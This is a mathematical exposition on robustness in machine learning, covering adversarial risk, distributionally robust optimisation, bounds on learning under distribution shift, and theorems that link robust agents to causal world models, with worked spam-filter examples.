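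Later work extends the law to other settings. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) considers other input distributions, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) concerns a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) states the original law with explicit constants, provided that nα² is at least 2¹²·ln(16/δ). For α = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, this condition requires about 2.4 million examples, so this version does not apply to a data set the size of MNIST at that α.

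### Fitting noisy labels

Learners that fit noise can be accurate but have an adversarial risk close to 1. The earlier singular-kernel filter is consistent even though it fits the 100 wrong labels among its 1,000 training emails, and it errs on about two in 100,000 new emails. But about 86 per cent of new emails lie within 0.01 of a mislabelled training email, and the filter misclassifies them if they are moved onto that training email. With a million training emails, a change of 0.00001 is enough to affect the same share. For any fixed ε, the adversarial risk therefore tends to 1 as the training set grows, while the ordinary risk tends to its minimum.

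Benign overfitting in linear regression has a similar weakness. In the earlier example with a million weak features, fitting the noise adds only about 1 per cent of the noise variance σ² to the expected squared error. But the weights that fit the noise form a vector of length about 10σ. Moving an input by a distance of 1, about a tenth of its typical length, can therefore change the prediction by 10σ and add about 100σ² to the squared error. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that fitting noise can make adversarial risk grow very large even when the true model is robust.

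Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found wrong labels in the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR too, and observed that robustly trained networks do not fit some of them. They identify label noise as one cause of adversarial vulnerability, but also found that removing the noisy labels was not enough to make networks robust.

### Measured accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with several robust methods. One of these, TRADES, penalises a network for changing its answers close to the training images. The table gives their results for ordinary training and for TRADES with a strong penalty:

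| Images | Largest pixel change | Ordinary: standard accuracy | Ordinary: robust accuracy | TRADES: standard accuracy | TRADES: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.5% | 86.0% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 95.9% | 2.7% | 91.8% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 84.5% | 48.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 93.5% | 7.9% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

High accuracy does not require adversarial robustness. On CIFAR-10, for example, a network with ordinary training correctly classified 94 per cent of unaltered images and none of the altered ones. Robust training reduced accuracy on unaltered images for every dataset tested except MNIST.

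Much of the remaining gap comes from poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had a robust accuracy of about 91 per cent on the training images but 49 per cent on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised robust accuracy on new images to 52 per cent without lowering standard accuracy. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that training methods account for part of the trade-off, but it doesn't show that better methods could eliminate it.

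The robust accuracies in the table are upper bounds, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that calculating a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general. For networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, one can instead calculate a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against every allowed change.

The figures are from 2020, so they do not show how large the gap is in 2025 or 2026. At the end of 2024, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* still described robust classifiers that generalise well as hard to learn, and emphasised the role of training set size.

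## Optimising against the worst plausible distribution

An adversary who alters test inputs gives a learner an obvious reason to prepare for the worst. But even without an adversary, when training and test examples come from the same distribution μ, the learner does not know μ. *Distributionally robust optimisation* surrounds the empirical distribution P̂ with an uncertainty set U of distributions that could plausibly have produced the sample. It then chooses the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk:

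minimise over h the value of max E_P[l(h, z)], with P ranging over U.

Optimising against the worst plausible distribution is maxmin expected utility with losses in place of utilities, and Xu's average of worst losses around the training examples is a special case. A later theorem comes close to showing that a good method has to guard against a worst case, although its definition of "good" is unusually demanding.

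### Measures of plausibility

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a shopkeeper who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so Scarf's kind of set stays large however much data the shopkeeper collects. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, report that critics found such methods too conservative. Since about 2013, researchers have often used the set of all distributions within some radius r of P̂ instead, which shrinks to P̂ alone as r falls to zero. There are several ways to measure the distance:

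- *Relative entropy:* D(P̂‖P) = Σ P̂(z)·ln(P̂(z)/P(z)).
- *Chi-squared divergence:* ½ Σ (P(z) − P̂(z))²/P̂(z).
- *Wasserstein distance:* the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn P̂ into P.

Relative entropy is not symmetric, and many papers use D(P‖P̂) instead. Both that version and the chi-squared divergence are infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome missing from the sample, so sets based on either one contain only reweighted versions of the training sample. D(P̂‖P) stays finite as long as P gives some probability to every outcome in the sample, so sets based on it also contain distributions that include unseen outcomes.

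For the 0–1 loss, the worst case is the highest error rate that a distribution in the set allows. The table gives it for two spam filters and a radius of 0.01:

| Uncertainty set | 10% training error | No training errors |
|---|---|---|
| D(P̂‖P) ≤ 0.01 | 0.148 | 0.010 |
| D(P‖P̂) ≤ 0.01 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Chi-squared divergence ≤ 0.01 | 0.142 | 0 |

If the filter makes no errors on the sample, reweighting the sample cannot produce any. With the divergence D(P̂‖P), unseen emails can have a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−r), or about 0.01, and in the worst case the filter misclassifies all of them.

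The lookup table that memorises its training emails has a true risk of 1/2, and neither value is a useful warning of this. A Wasserstein set can do better because, like Xu's small sets around the training examples, it allows for emails that differ slightly from those in the sample. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and its Applications in Machine Learning*, Kang offers this as an explanation of why many learning algorithms perform well on new data.

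### Chi-squared sets and variance

Reweighting the sample has a simple effect on the expected loss. Let lᵢ be the loss on training example i, l̄ the average loss and s² the variance of the losses. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use a chi-squared set of radius ρ/n. An adversary who gives example i the weight 1/n + uᵢ must then satisfy Σuᵢ = 0 and Σuᵢ² ≤ 2ρ/n². The new weights raise the average loss by Σuᵢ(lᵢ − l̄). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(2ρs²/n), and the adversary reaches the limit by making each uᵢ proportional to lᵢ − l̄. Therefore

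max E_P[l] = l̄ + √(2ρs²/n).

The equality holds if none of the new weights is negative, which means √(2ρ/n)·(l̄ − lᵢ) ≤ s for every i. Otherwise the right side is only an upper bound, which exceeds the true worst case by at most 2Mρ/n if the losses lie in a range of width M.

For a filter that misclassifies 100 of 1,000 training emails, ρ = 10 gives a radius of 0.01. The adversary raises the weight of each misclassified email by about 42 per cent and lowers the weight of every other email by about 5 per cent, which raises the error rate from 0.1 to 0.142, as in the table.

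Minimising the average loss plus a variance term is an older idea, but the variance term usually makes the problem non-convex and hard to solve. The worst-case problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in the parameters of the predictor. Duchi and Namkoong also prove that, with high probability, the resulting predictor ĥ satisfies

R(ĥ) ≤ inf over h of [R(h) + 2√(2ρ·Var(l(h, z))/n)] + Cρ/n,

where C is a constant. If some predictor has both low risk and low variance, the excess risk is therefore close to order 1/n. In one of their examples, the excess risk of the robust method falls as (ln n)/n and that of empirical risk minimisation only as 1/√n.

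The robust method doesn't always have an advantage. In classical estimation problems with a correctly specified model, it is less efficient because the variance term adds a bias of order √(ρ/n). In Duchi and Namkoong's classification experiments, it improved accuracy on rare classes but slightly reduced it on common ones.

The variance term also does not always change which predictor the robust learner picks. With the 0–1 loss, a filter with training error m has variance m(1 − m), so its worst-case error increases with m as long as m is below 1/2. The robust learner therefore picks the filter with the lowest training error, as empirical risk minimisation does. The two methods can pick different predictors only if predictors with similar average losses can have different variances, as with the hinge loss.

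### Wasserstein sets and norm penalties

A Wasserstein set penalises predictors whose loss changes quickly from one example to a nearby one. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving probability over an average distance of r raises the expected loss by at most rL. So

max E_P[l] ≤ l̄ + rL.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, the two sides are equal if the loss is convex in the example and examples may lie anywhere in the space. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss and fixed labels, L is the dual norm ‖w‖* of the weights. The worst case is then the average hinge loss plus r‖w‖*, and multiplying this by n gives the objective of a support vector machine with c = nr. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) develops this link between worst cases and norm penalties. Its proof writes a convex loss as the maximum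 of many linear functions, for each of which the most harmful direction is easy to find.

Unlike the equality that Xu and colleagues proved for support vector machines, this one also holds for separable classes. In the earlier case with examples (2, +1) and (−2, −1), w = 1 and b = 0, setting c = 0.5 gives r = 0.25 because there are two examples. Xu's adversary had to move whole examples and could not cause any loss here. The Wasserstein adversary can move a small part of the probability far away. Moving a probability of 0.001 from x = 2 to x = −248 uses the whole budget, since 0.001 × 250 = 0.25. The hinge loss there is 249, so the expected loss rises by 0.249. Moving smaller probabilities further brings the increase as close as desired to r‖w‖* = 0.25.

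This explains the penalty mathematically, but only by guarding against extremely unusual emails. If x must lie between −2 and 2, the most harmful move is from one end to the other, which covers a distance of 4 and raises the hinge loss by 3. The worst case is then 0.25 × ¾ = 0.1875, which is less than the usual penalty.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy derive the unsquared version of Lasso, or *square-root Lasso*, in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016). Here the distance between two houses is the largest difference in any feature, prices may not change, and r limits the root mean square of the distances instead of their average. Then

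max √E_P[(y − x·v)²] = ‖y − Xv‖₂/√n + r‖v‖₁.

Moving a house by a distance t changes its residual by at most t‖v‖₁, so by the triangle inequality the left side can't exceed the right. The adversary reaches this bound by moving each house a distance proportional to the size of its residual. Multiplying the right side by √n gives the objective of Xu and colleagues with c = √n·r.

Kang points out that logistic regression also has this form and that the strength of the penalty corresponds exactly to the size of the set. A user can therefore choose the penalty by estimating how far the true distribution is likely to be from the sample.

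The constant L depends on the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, even far from the data. With a root-mean-square budget and a smooth enough loss, the worst case for small r is instead approximately l̄ plus r times the root mean square of the slopes at the training examples. This approximation doesn't require a convex loss.

### The size of the set

With probability at least 1 − η, the set contains the true distribution μ, and every predictor's risk is at most its worst-case loss. As in Xu's consistency argument, the learner's risk is then at most the worst-case loss of h*, the predictor with the lowest risk. The excess risk is therefore at most the difference between the worst-case loss of h* and its risk, which doesn't depend on any other predictor in the class. Zeng (2024), in *Distributional robustness and machine learning methods for stochastic decision-making*, derives generalisation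 bounds with this property.

But a set may have to be large to contain μ. For a Wasserstein set and d measurements, with d greater than two, the required radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d). With ten measurements, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. If μ has a density, the relative entropy and chi-squared sets never contain μ, because P̂ puts all its probability on n points. For linear predictors, only the distribution along one direction matters, and a Wasserstein radius of order 1/√n is enough.

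Kuhn and colleagues also describe how the learner behaves when the set need not contain μ. Jose Blanchet and Alexander Shapiro identify a critical rate of 1/√n for shrinking the radius, under suitable regularity conditions. If the radius shrinks faster than this, the protection is negligible compared with the sampling error and the learner behaves like empirical risk minimisation. At exactly this rate, the protection adds a bias that acts as a regulariser. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates the sampling error.

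### The least conservative reliable estimate

So far, we have assumed a worst-case method. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) start from a requirement on cost estimates and prove that the best way to meet it is to take the worst case over a set of distributions defined by relative entropy.

They assume that there are k possible outcomes and that the data are n independent draws from an unknown distribution P. A decision x, such as the choice of a spam filter, has an expected cost c(x, P). An estimation rule ĉ estimates this cost as ĉ(x, P̂), where P̂ is the list of observed frequencies, and must be continuous in both x and P̂. The rule *disappoints* if the true cost is higher than the estimate.

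The average cost in the sample typically disappoints about half the time, however large the sample, because its errors are approximately symmetric around zero. Van Parys and colleagues demand that the probability of disappointment fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), to first order in the exponent:

lim sup (1/n)·ln P(c(x, P) > ĉ(x, P̂)) ≤ −r for every decision x and every distribution P.

A rule can easily meet this demand by always giving a very high estimate. They therefore look for the least conservative rule, meaning the one with the lowest estimates. Such a rule might not exist, since one rule could give lower estimates on some samples and another rule on others. Their theorem is that, for r > 0, a single rule is lowest for every decision and every sample:

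ĉᵣ(x, P̂) = max c(x, P) over all P with D(P̂‖P) ≤ r.

The demand does not mention uncertainty sets or worst cases, and the rules may be any continuous functions of the observed frequencies.

### The large-deviation argument

The proof depends on how quickly misleading samples become rare. Suppose outcome i has probability P(i) and makes up a share Q(i) of the sample. Any particular sequence with these shares has probability exp(n·Σ Q(i) ln P(i)). There are roughly exp(−n·Σ Q(i) ln Q(i)) such sequences, so

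P(P̂ = Q) ≈ exp(−n·D(Q‖P)).

This is the core of Sanov's theorem. The observed frequencies can take at most (n + 1)^k values, a number that grows too slowly to affect the exponent.

The rule ĉᵣ meets the requirement because it predicts the highest cost over all distributions within r of P̂. The true cost can exceed this prediction only if the true distribution P lies outside that set, so that D(P̂‖P) > r. By the counting argument, this has probability at most (n + 1)^k·e^(−rn).

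To see that no rule can be lower, suppose a rival gives a lower estimate than ĉᵣ for some decision and some observed frequencies Q. Let P₀ be the worst distribution in the set around Q, so that its cost equals the estimate of ĉᵣ. Mixing P₀ slightly with Q and with the uniform distribution gives a distribution P₂ with three properties:

- Every outcome has positive probability.
- The cost under P₂ is still above the rival's estimate.
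- D(Q‖P₂) equals some r₂ < r.

If P₂ is the true distribution, the rival disappoints whenever the observed frequencies are close enough to Q, because its estimates vary continuously with those frequencies. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of such frequencies falls no faster than e^(−r₂n), which is slower than required.

For a filter with a training error of 0.1 and r = 0.01, the estimate q is the larger solution of

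0.1·ln(0.1/q) + 0.9·ln(0.9/(1 − q)) = 0.01,

which is about 0.148. If the true error rate were that high, the probability of 100 or fewer errors on 1,000 emails would be at most e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Suppose a rival reports 0.14 instead. If the true error rate is 0.145, the rival disappoints when the training error is close to 0.1, and the probability of this falls only like e^(−0.009n). The estimates of 0.145 and 0.142 from the other two sets in the table are also too low to meet the demand.

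The same reasoning explains the order of the arguments in D(P̂‖P). The requirement must hold for every distribution that could have produced the sample, including those with outcomes that have not occurred yet. For small r, if every possible outcome has occurred, the estimate is close to l̄ + s·√(2r), so quadrupling r doubles the safety margin. The chi-squared set gives the same approximation.

Van Parys and colleagues prove in a second theorem that choosing the decision with the lowest ĉᵣ gives the lowest estimated cost among all methods whose estimate for their chosen decision meets the demand. Kuhn and colleagues report that Tobias Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn later extended the approach to parametric families of distributions and to some dependent data, including data from Markov chains. Their uncertainty set replaces relative entropy with the function that determines how quickly the estimator's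 errors become rare.

### Demands on estimates and demands on risk

The theorem establishes a necessary condition, since every continuous rule that meets the demand must report an estimate at least as high as ĉᵣ on every sample. But the condition applies to the reported estimate and need not change the choice of predictor. A learner could choose the filter with the lowest training error and report that error plus √(r/2). For r = 0.01 and a training error of 0.1, it would report 0.171. This meets the demand because any distribution with D(P̂‖P) ≤ r gives every event a probability within √(r/2) of its probability under P̂. Empirical risk minimisation with a fixed safety margin is therefore reliable in the required sense, though more conservative than necessary.

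Even the least conservative method often chooses the filter with the lowest training error. With the 0–1 loss, ĉᵣ increases with the training error, so both rank filters in the same order (unless some filter can't err on any possible email). For such problems, the theorem requires a cautious estimate of how well the filter will perform, but not a different filter.

With other costs, the robust choice can be permanently worse. Suppose a shopkeeper can order from a supplier who always charges €10 or from one who charges €5 or €14 with equal probability, which averages €9.50. If r = 0.01 and both of the second supplier's prices have appeared equally often, the worst distribution in the set gives €14 a probability of about 0.57, so the estimated cost is about €10.13. The shopkeeper therefore orders from the first supplier, and more data will not change this because r stays fixed. After 1,000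 recorded prices, a shopkeeper who compares average prices has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of picking the cheaper supplier, even though the second supplier's recorded average is below its true mean about half the time.

Van Parys and colleagues' method is therefore not consistent, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. When a learner is judged by its average risk, there is no reason to make disappointment exponentially rare, and in this example allowing frequent small disappointments lowers the average risk.

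The assumption of finitely many outcomes also matters. The general bound (n + 1)^k·e^(−rn) holds for all k, but with 1,000 possible outcomes and r = 0.01 it falls below 1 only after about 1.4 million examples. With infinitely many outcomes, it gives no guarantee. For example, the lookup table's ĉᵣ stays at about 0.01, far below the true risk, however large the sample.

Amine Bennouna and Van Parys showed in 2021 that a weaker requirement can restore consistency. For example, if the probability of disappointment only has to fall like e^(−√n), the radius can shrink like 1/√n. For a training error of 0.1, the estimate then falls from 0.148 at 10,000 examples to 0.114 at a million. The shopkeeper would switch to the cheaper supplier after about 26,000 recorded prices.

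## Test data from a different distribution

A company may install a spam filter that another company trained on its own mail. The filter then sorts emails from a different distribution than its training emails, and a low risk on the training distribution does not guarantee a low risk on the new one. Researchers call the distribution of the training data the *source* and the one on which the predictor is used the *target*. Any difference between them is a *distribution shift*.

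The most studied kind is *covariate shift*, in which some inputs become more or less common but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, the second company may receive more invoices and fewer newsletters, but its staff mark the same messages as spam. In other shifts the labels change too, as when the second company's staff count all newsletters as spam.

### Two meanings of success

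If success means low risk on every distribution in some set, robustness to that set is necessary by definition, since a learner that does badly on one of the distributions has failed. Training against the worst distribution in a set is meant to achieve this kind of success. If success means low risk on the source distribution, the claim that robustness is necessary is no longer settled by definition, and it is false.

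Suppose emails are between 1 and 1,000 words long and a spam filter can only count words. Source emails all have an odd number of words and are wanted, while target emails all have an even number of words. The target emails are all spam in world A and all wanted in world B. A learner that returns "nothing is spam" makes no errors on source emails in either world, but it misclassifies every target email in world A.

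No other learner can do well in both worlds. If its filter marks a share a of the target emails as spam, its error is 1 − a in world A and a in world B. The two errors add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. More source emails or unlabelled target emails don't help, because they are the same in both worlds. The example adapts a construction from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010).

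The weaker reading of the necessity claim fails here too. The source problem is trivial, yet no learner is robust to a set of targets that contains both worlds. Most people would guess that an email of 200 words resembles one of 199 or 201 words and choose "nothing is spam". That guess is an assumption about the target that the training data cannot confirm.

The worlds can differ this much only because the target emails never occur in training. Suppose instead that covariate shift holds and that no kind of email is more than B times as common in the target as in the source. Each mistake then counts at most B times as much as before, so

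R_T(h) ≤ B·R_S(h),

where R_S and R_T are the risks on source and target. The same factor limits how far the risk exceeds the Bayes risk. If B = 3 and a filter is 1 percentage point above the Bayes risk on the source, it is at most 3 points above it on the target. Every learner that converges to the Bayes risk on the source therefore does so on all such targets, and robustness to this set of shifts really is necessary for that kind of success.

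But this result is of limited use when the possible inputs far outnumber the examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* points out that the same input is then unlikely to occur in both the training and the test sample. Almost any labels on the two samples are therefore compatible with covariate shift.

### A bound on the target risk

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does not assume covariate shift. For classification with two labels and every predictor h in a class H,

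R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The first term is the source risk, which a learner can estimate from its training data.

The second term measures how different the source and target inputs are, as far as predictors in H can detect. Any two predictors h and h′ in H have some probability of disagreeing on a source input and some probability of disagreeing on a target input. The largest difference between these two probabilities, over all pairs, is ½d, where d is the HΔH-divergence. For example, two threshold filters disagree on an interval of values. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and between 0.2 and 1.2 in the target, the interval from 0 to 0.2 gives the largest difference, so ½d = 0.2.

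The third term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target risk that a single predictor in H can reach. It is large if no predictor in H has low risk on both distributions, for instance because their labelling rules conflict.

The proof takes the predictor h* that attains λ and uses it as a bridge between the two distributions:

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*)

≤ R_T(h*) + P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½d

≤ R_T(h*) + R_S(h*) + R_S(h) + ½d.

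The first step holds because h can err only where h* errs or the two disagree. The second replaces the target distribution with the source distribution, which changes the probability of disagreement by at most ½d. The third holds because one of two disagreeing predictors must be wrong. With a source risk of 0.03, ½d = 0.2 and λ = 0.02, the target risk is at most 0.25.

A simpler bound replaces d with the largest difference in probability over all events. But finite samples of arbitrary distributions don't give a reliable estimate of that difference, and it is often needlessly large. In the word-count example it is 1, because the event "the number of words is even" has probability 0 in the source and 1 in the target. Threshold filters can't detect this because any interval of lengths contains nearly the same share of source and target emails, so ½d is only 0.002.

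If H has finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, unlabelled samples are enough to estimate d, but many are needed. For thresholds at 95 per cent confidence, estimating d this way adds about 0.19 to the bound with 10,000 unlabelled emails from each distribution, and about 0.02 with a million.

However, the learner cannot estimate λ without target labels, because it has the same data in worlds A and B. In world B, "nothing is spam" is perfect on both distributions, so λ = 0 and the bound is 0.002. In world A, any threshold filter that catches target spam also mislabels nearly as large a share of source emails, so λ = 0.998 and the bound is 1, which equals the target risk of "nothing is spam".

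One labelled target email would be enough to tell which world it is. More generally, Ben-David and colleagues recommend minimising a weighted average of the two training errors, with weight α on the target sample and 1 − α on the source sample. The weighted risk differs from the target risk by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the numerical example above, α = 0.8 reduces this bound from 0.22 to 0.044, but putting more weight on a small target sample makes the weighted training error a noisier estimate of the weighted risk.

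### Assumptions that are not enough

The bound gives a guarantee when both d and λ are small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* examines whether a better learner could succeed with only one of these conditions if covariate shift also holds. The learner receives any amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

The word-count example shows that covariate shift and a small d are not enough to guarantee low target error. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no email occurs in both source and target, so no label can conflict. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct such distributions for any class of finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension over infinitely many inputs. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

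Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either. Suppose all source emails have at most 900 words and are wanted, while all target emails are longer. If the long emails are spam, a threshold at 901 words is perfect on both distributions. If they are wanted, the rule "nothing is spam" is perfect on both. So λ is zero either way, but the learner can't tell which labelling is correct.

In both theorems, a small d or λ is necessary only for a guarantee. A particular learner may still succeed without it by guessing correctly. Assuming covariate shift does not improve the worst-case guarantee, because the assumption cannot replace either condition and is unnecessary when both hold.

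A popular remedy is to reweight the source examples so that their inputs resemble the target's. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives one case where this solves the problem and another where it ruins the result. In the source, each email's input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and emails are spam below 0.7, wanted between 0.7 and 0.9, and spam again above 0.9. The learner must choose a threshold below which everything is labeled spam. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the emails above 0.9. Suppose all target emails are above 0.9.

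- If the labels stay the same, the threshold at 0.7 is wrong about every target email. Reweighting makes the learner concentrate on the top tenth, and its target error falls to zero.
- If the target's users want those emails, the threshold at 0.7 is right about all of them, and reweighting raises the target error from zero to 1.

Covariate shift holds only in the first case, so a user who knew it held could safely reweight. But the available data are identical in both cases, so they cannot show whether it holds. The first case also shows why the earlier guarantee needs convergence to the Bayes risk. The target emails are ten times as common in the target as in the source, and the best threshold's risk rises from 0.1 on the source to 1 on the target.

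### Algorithmic robustness under shift

Xu and Mannor conjectured that their bound for (K, ε)-robust algorithms extends to "mismatched datasets", in which the training and test distributions differ slightly, for example by a small relative entropy. They expected the bound to gain a term that depends on the size of the difference.

Let m be half the sum, over all K cells, of the absolute difference between a cell's source and target probabilities. This is the share of probability that must move between cells to turn one distribution into the other. If losses lie between 0 and M, a short calculation shows that the target risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most the original bound plus M·m, with the same probability as before.

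The original proof compares each cell's share of the training sample with its probability under the source. Using the target's probabilities instead changes the weighted average of the losses by at most M·m. The rest of the proof still holds, because the robustness condition covers every point in a training example's cell, whichever distribution the point comes from. By Pinsker's inequality, a relative entropy of D between the distributions implies m ≤ √(D/2). For the filter with 200 cells and 10,000 training emails, D = 0.01 raises the bound from 0.168 to at most 0.239.

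Shifts within a cell add nothing to the bound beyond ε, so a robust algorithm tolerates many small changes to its inputs at once. If the partition separates labels, changing an email's label moves it to a different cell, which counts toward m. In world A, all the probability moves from "wanted" cells to "spam" cells, so m = 1 and the bound is vacuous. As with λ, the user can't rule this out without target labels.

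In 2024, Yingtian Zou, Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues applied algorithmic robustness to shifted data in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*. They linked it to the sharpness of the minimum that training finds, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the network's weights change. Such bounds make robustness sufficient but not necessary for a small loss of accuracy under a limited shift, since an algorithm without the (K, ε) property may also do well on the target data.

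### Causal models as a requirement for robustness

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a robust agent, meaning one with low regret under a large set of distribution shifts, must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. *Regret* is the difference between the best achievable expected utility and the agent's own expected utility.

They describe the environment by a causal Bayesian network. This is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. A shift is an *intervention* on the network, such as fixing a variable at some value or changing its value by a rule that ignores all other variables. The set also includes mixtures, which apply each of several interventions with some probability. The theorem requires the agent to have low regret under all of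 them, and it rests on further assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not influence the variables on which its utility depends. This holds for ordinary classification but not for a robot that moves objects around.
- No single way of deciding is best for every distribution of the environment. Otherwise the agent could handle all shifts without knowing anything.
- The agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs here is also necessary when it has to detect the shift itself.

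Under these assumptions, optimal decisions for all the shifts determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. Finely tuned environments can be exceptions, for instance if a variable changes the variance of the utility but never its average, but they have probability zero under any smooth distribution of the network's parameters.

The proof recovers the network by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent has to switch a spam filter on or off before an email arrives. Its utility is 1 if the filter is on for spam or off for wanted mail, and 0 otherwise. A spam campaign is under way 30 per cent of the time. The next email is spam with probability 0.8 during a campaign and 0.1 otherwise, so the overall probability of spam is 0.31. An investigator knows the utility function and can observe the agent's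 decisions, but does not know these probabilities.

The investigator considers a mixed shift that starts a campaign with probability q and otherwise delivers a wanted email. If p is the probability of spam during a campaign, switching the filter on changes the expected utility by

q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1.

An optimal agent therefore switches the filter on once q exceeds 1/(2p). If it does so at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. Similar mixtures, with a spam email as the alternative, show that the probability of spam is 0.1 without a campaign and 0.31 without any intervention. Because starting or stopping a campaign changes the probability of spam, campaigns cause spam. Solving 0.8a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.31 gives the frequency of campaigns, a = 0.3. In larger networks, the same method first recovers the direct causes of the utility, then the causes of those causes, and so on. *Summary of Robust Agents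 Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes this induction as the intuition behind the theorem.

If the agent is not optimal, the recovered model is only approximate. With a regret of at most 0.02, the agent may change its decision slightly too early or too late, and the investigator can only conclude that p is between about 0.78 and 0.82. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret, the error in the model grows in proportion to the regret. Because of this error, weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

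### What low regret can and cannot require

The theorem restricts what a learner can achieve with ordinary training data. Suppose the agent knows only how often campaigns and spam occur together. These frequencies fit a world in which campaigns cause spam, but they also fit one in which spam causes campaigns, say because a monitoring service declares a campaign whenever spam arrives. If someone declares a campaign, the probability of spam rises to 0.8 in the first world but stays at 0.31 in the second. Leaving the filter off then gives a regret of 0.6 in the first world, and switching it on gives a regret of 0.38 in the second. Even an agent that chooses at random with the best possible odds can't guarantee a regret below about 0.23. As in the word-count example, the two worlds agree on all the training data, and here they differ only in the direction of cause and effect.

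The result assumes robustness, so it does not support the claim that success requires robustness. An agent that only has to do well on the source distribution needs the probability of spam under normal conditions, 0.31, and can ignore campaigns.

"Learned" also has a weak meaning here. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that one can calculate the model from the agent's decisions under all the shifts. A table listing the best decision for each shift would qualify, even if nothing in the agent resembled a graph of causes. The required set of shifts is very large, since it includes interventions on variables that the agent can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer shifts to have partial causal knowledge.

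Later work relaxes several assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as industrial robots. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) limits average instead of maximum regret and allows randomised decisions. Both earlier approaches extract the model by telling the agent which shift or task it faces and recording its choice. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that receive no such information and have to infer their situation from experience, so any model of the world must be in their memory.

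A related theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals, with a probability of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices between incompatible goals, one can calculate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

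√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075 when n = 101 and 0.024 when n = 1,001. But even optimal choices give no useful bound on P if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes. What an agent must know therefore depends on how broadly it has to succeed.

### Accuracy on source and target in practice

Accuracy on the source and accuracy on the target often rise together, although the first doesn't guarantee the second. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing networks lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images. But networks that were more accurate on the old test sets also tended to be more accurate on the new ones.

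John Miller and colleagues reported in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that this pattern also holds for satellite images and photographs of wildlife from new places. When they plotted accuracy on the new data against accuracy on the original data, using a suitable scale, many different networks lay close to a straight line, whatever their design, training time or amount of training data. This relation is more precise than domain adaptation theory would suggest, since the theory only limits how far a predictor's risks on the two distributions can differ.

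Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations, for instance on Camelyon17, where networks have to detect tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. In the WILDS benchmark of 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of about 93 per cent at the training hospitals and 70 per cent at the new one. Accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of about 6 points across repeated training runs, so networks with the same design and training data differed considerably in how well they worked on its slides.

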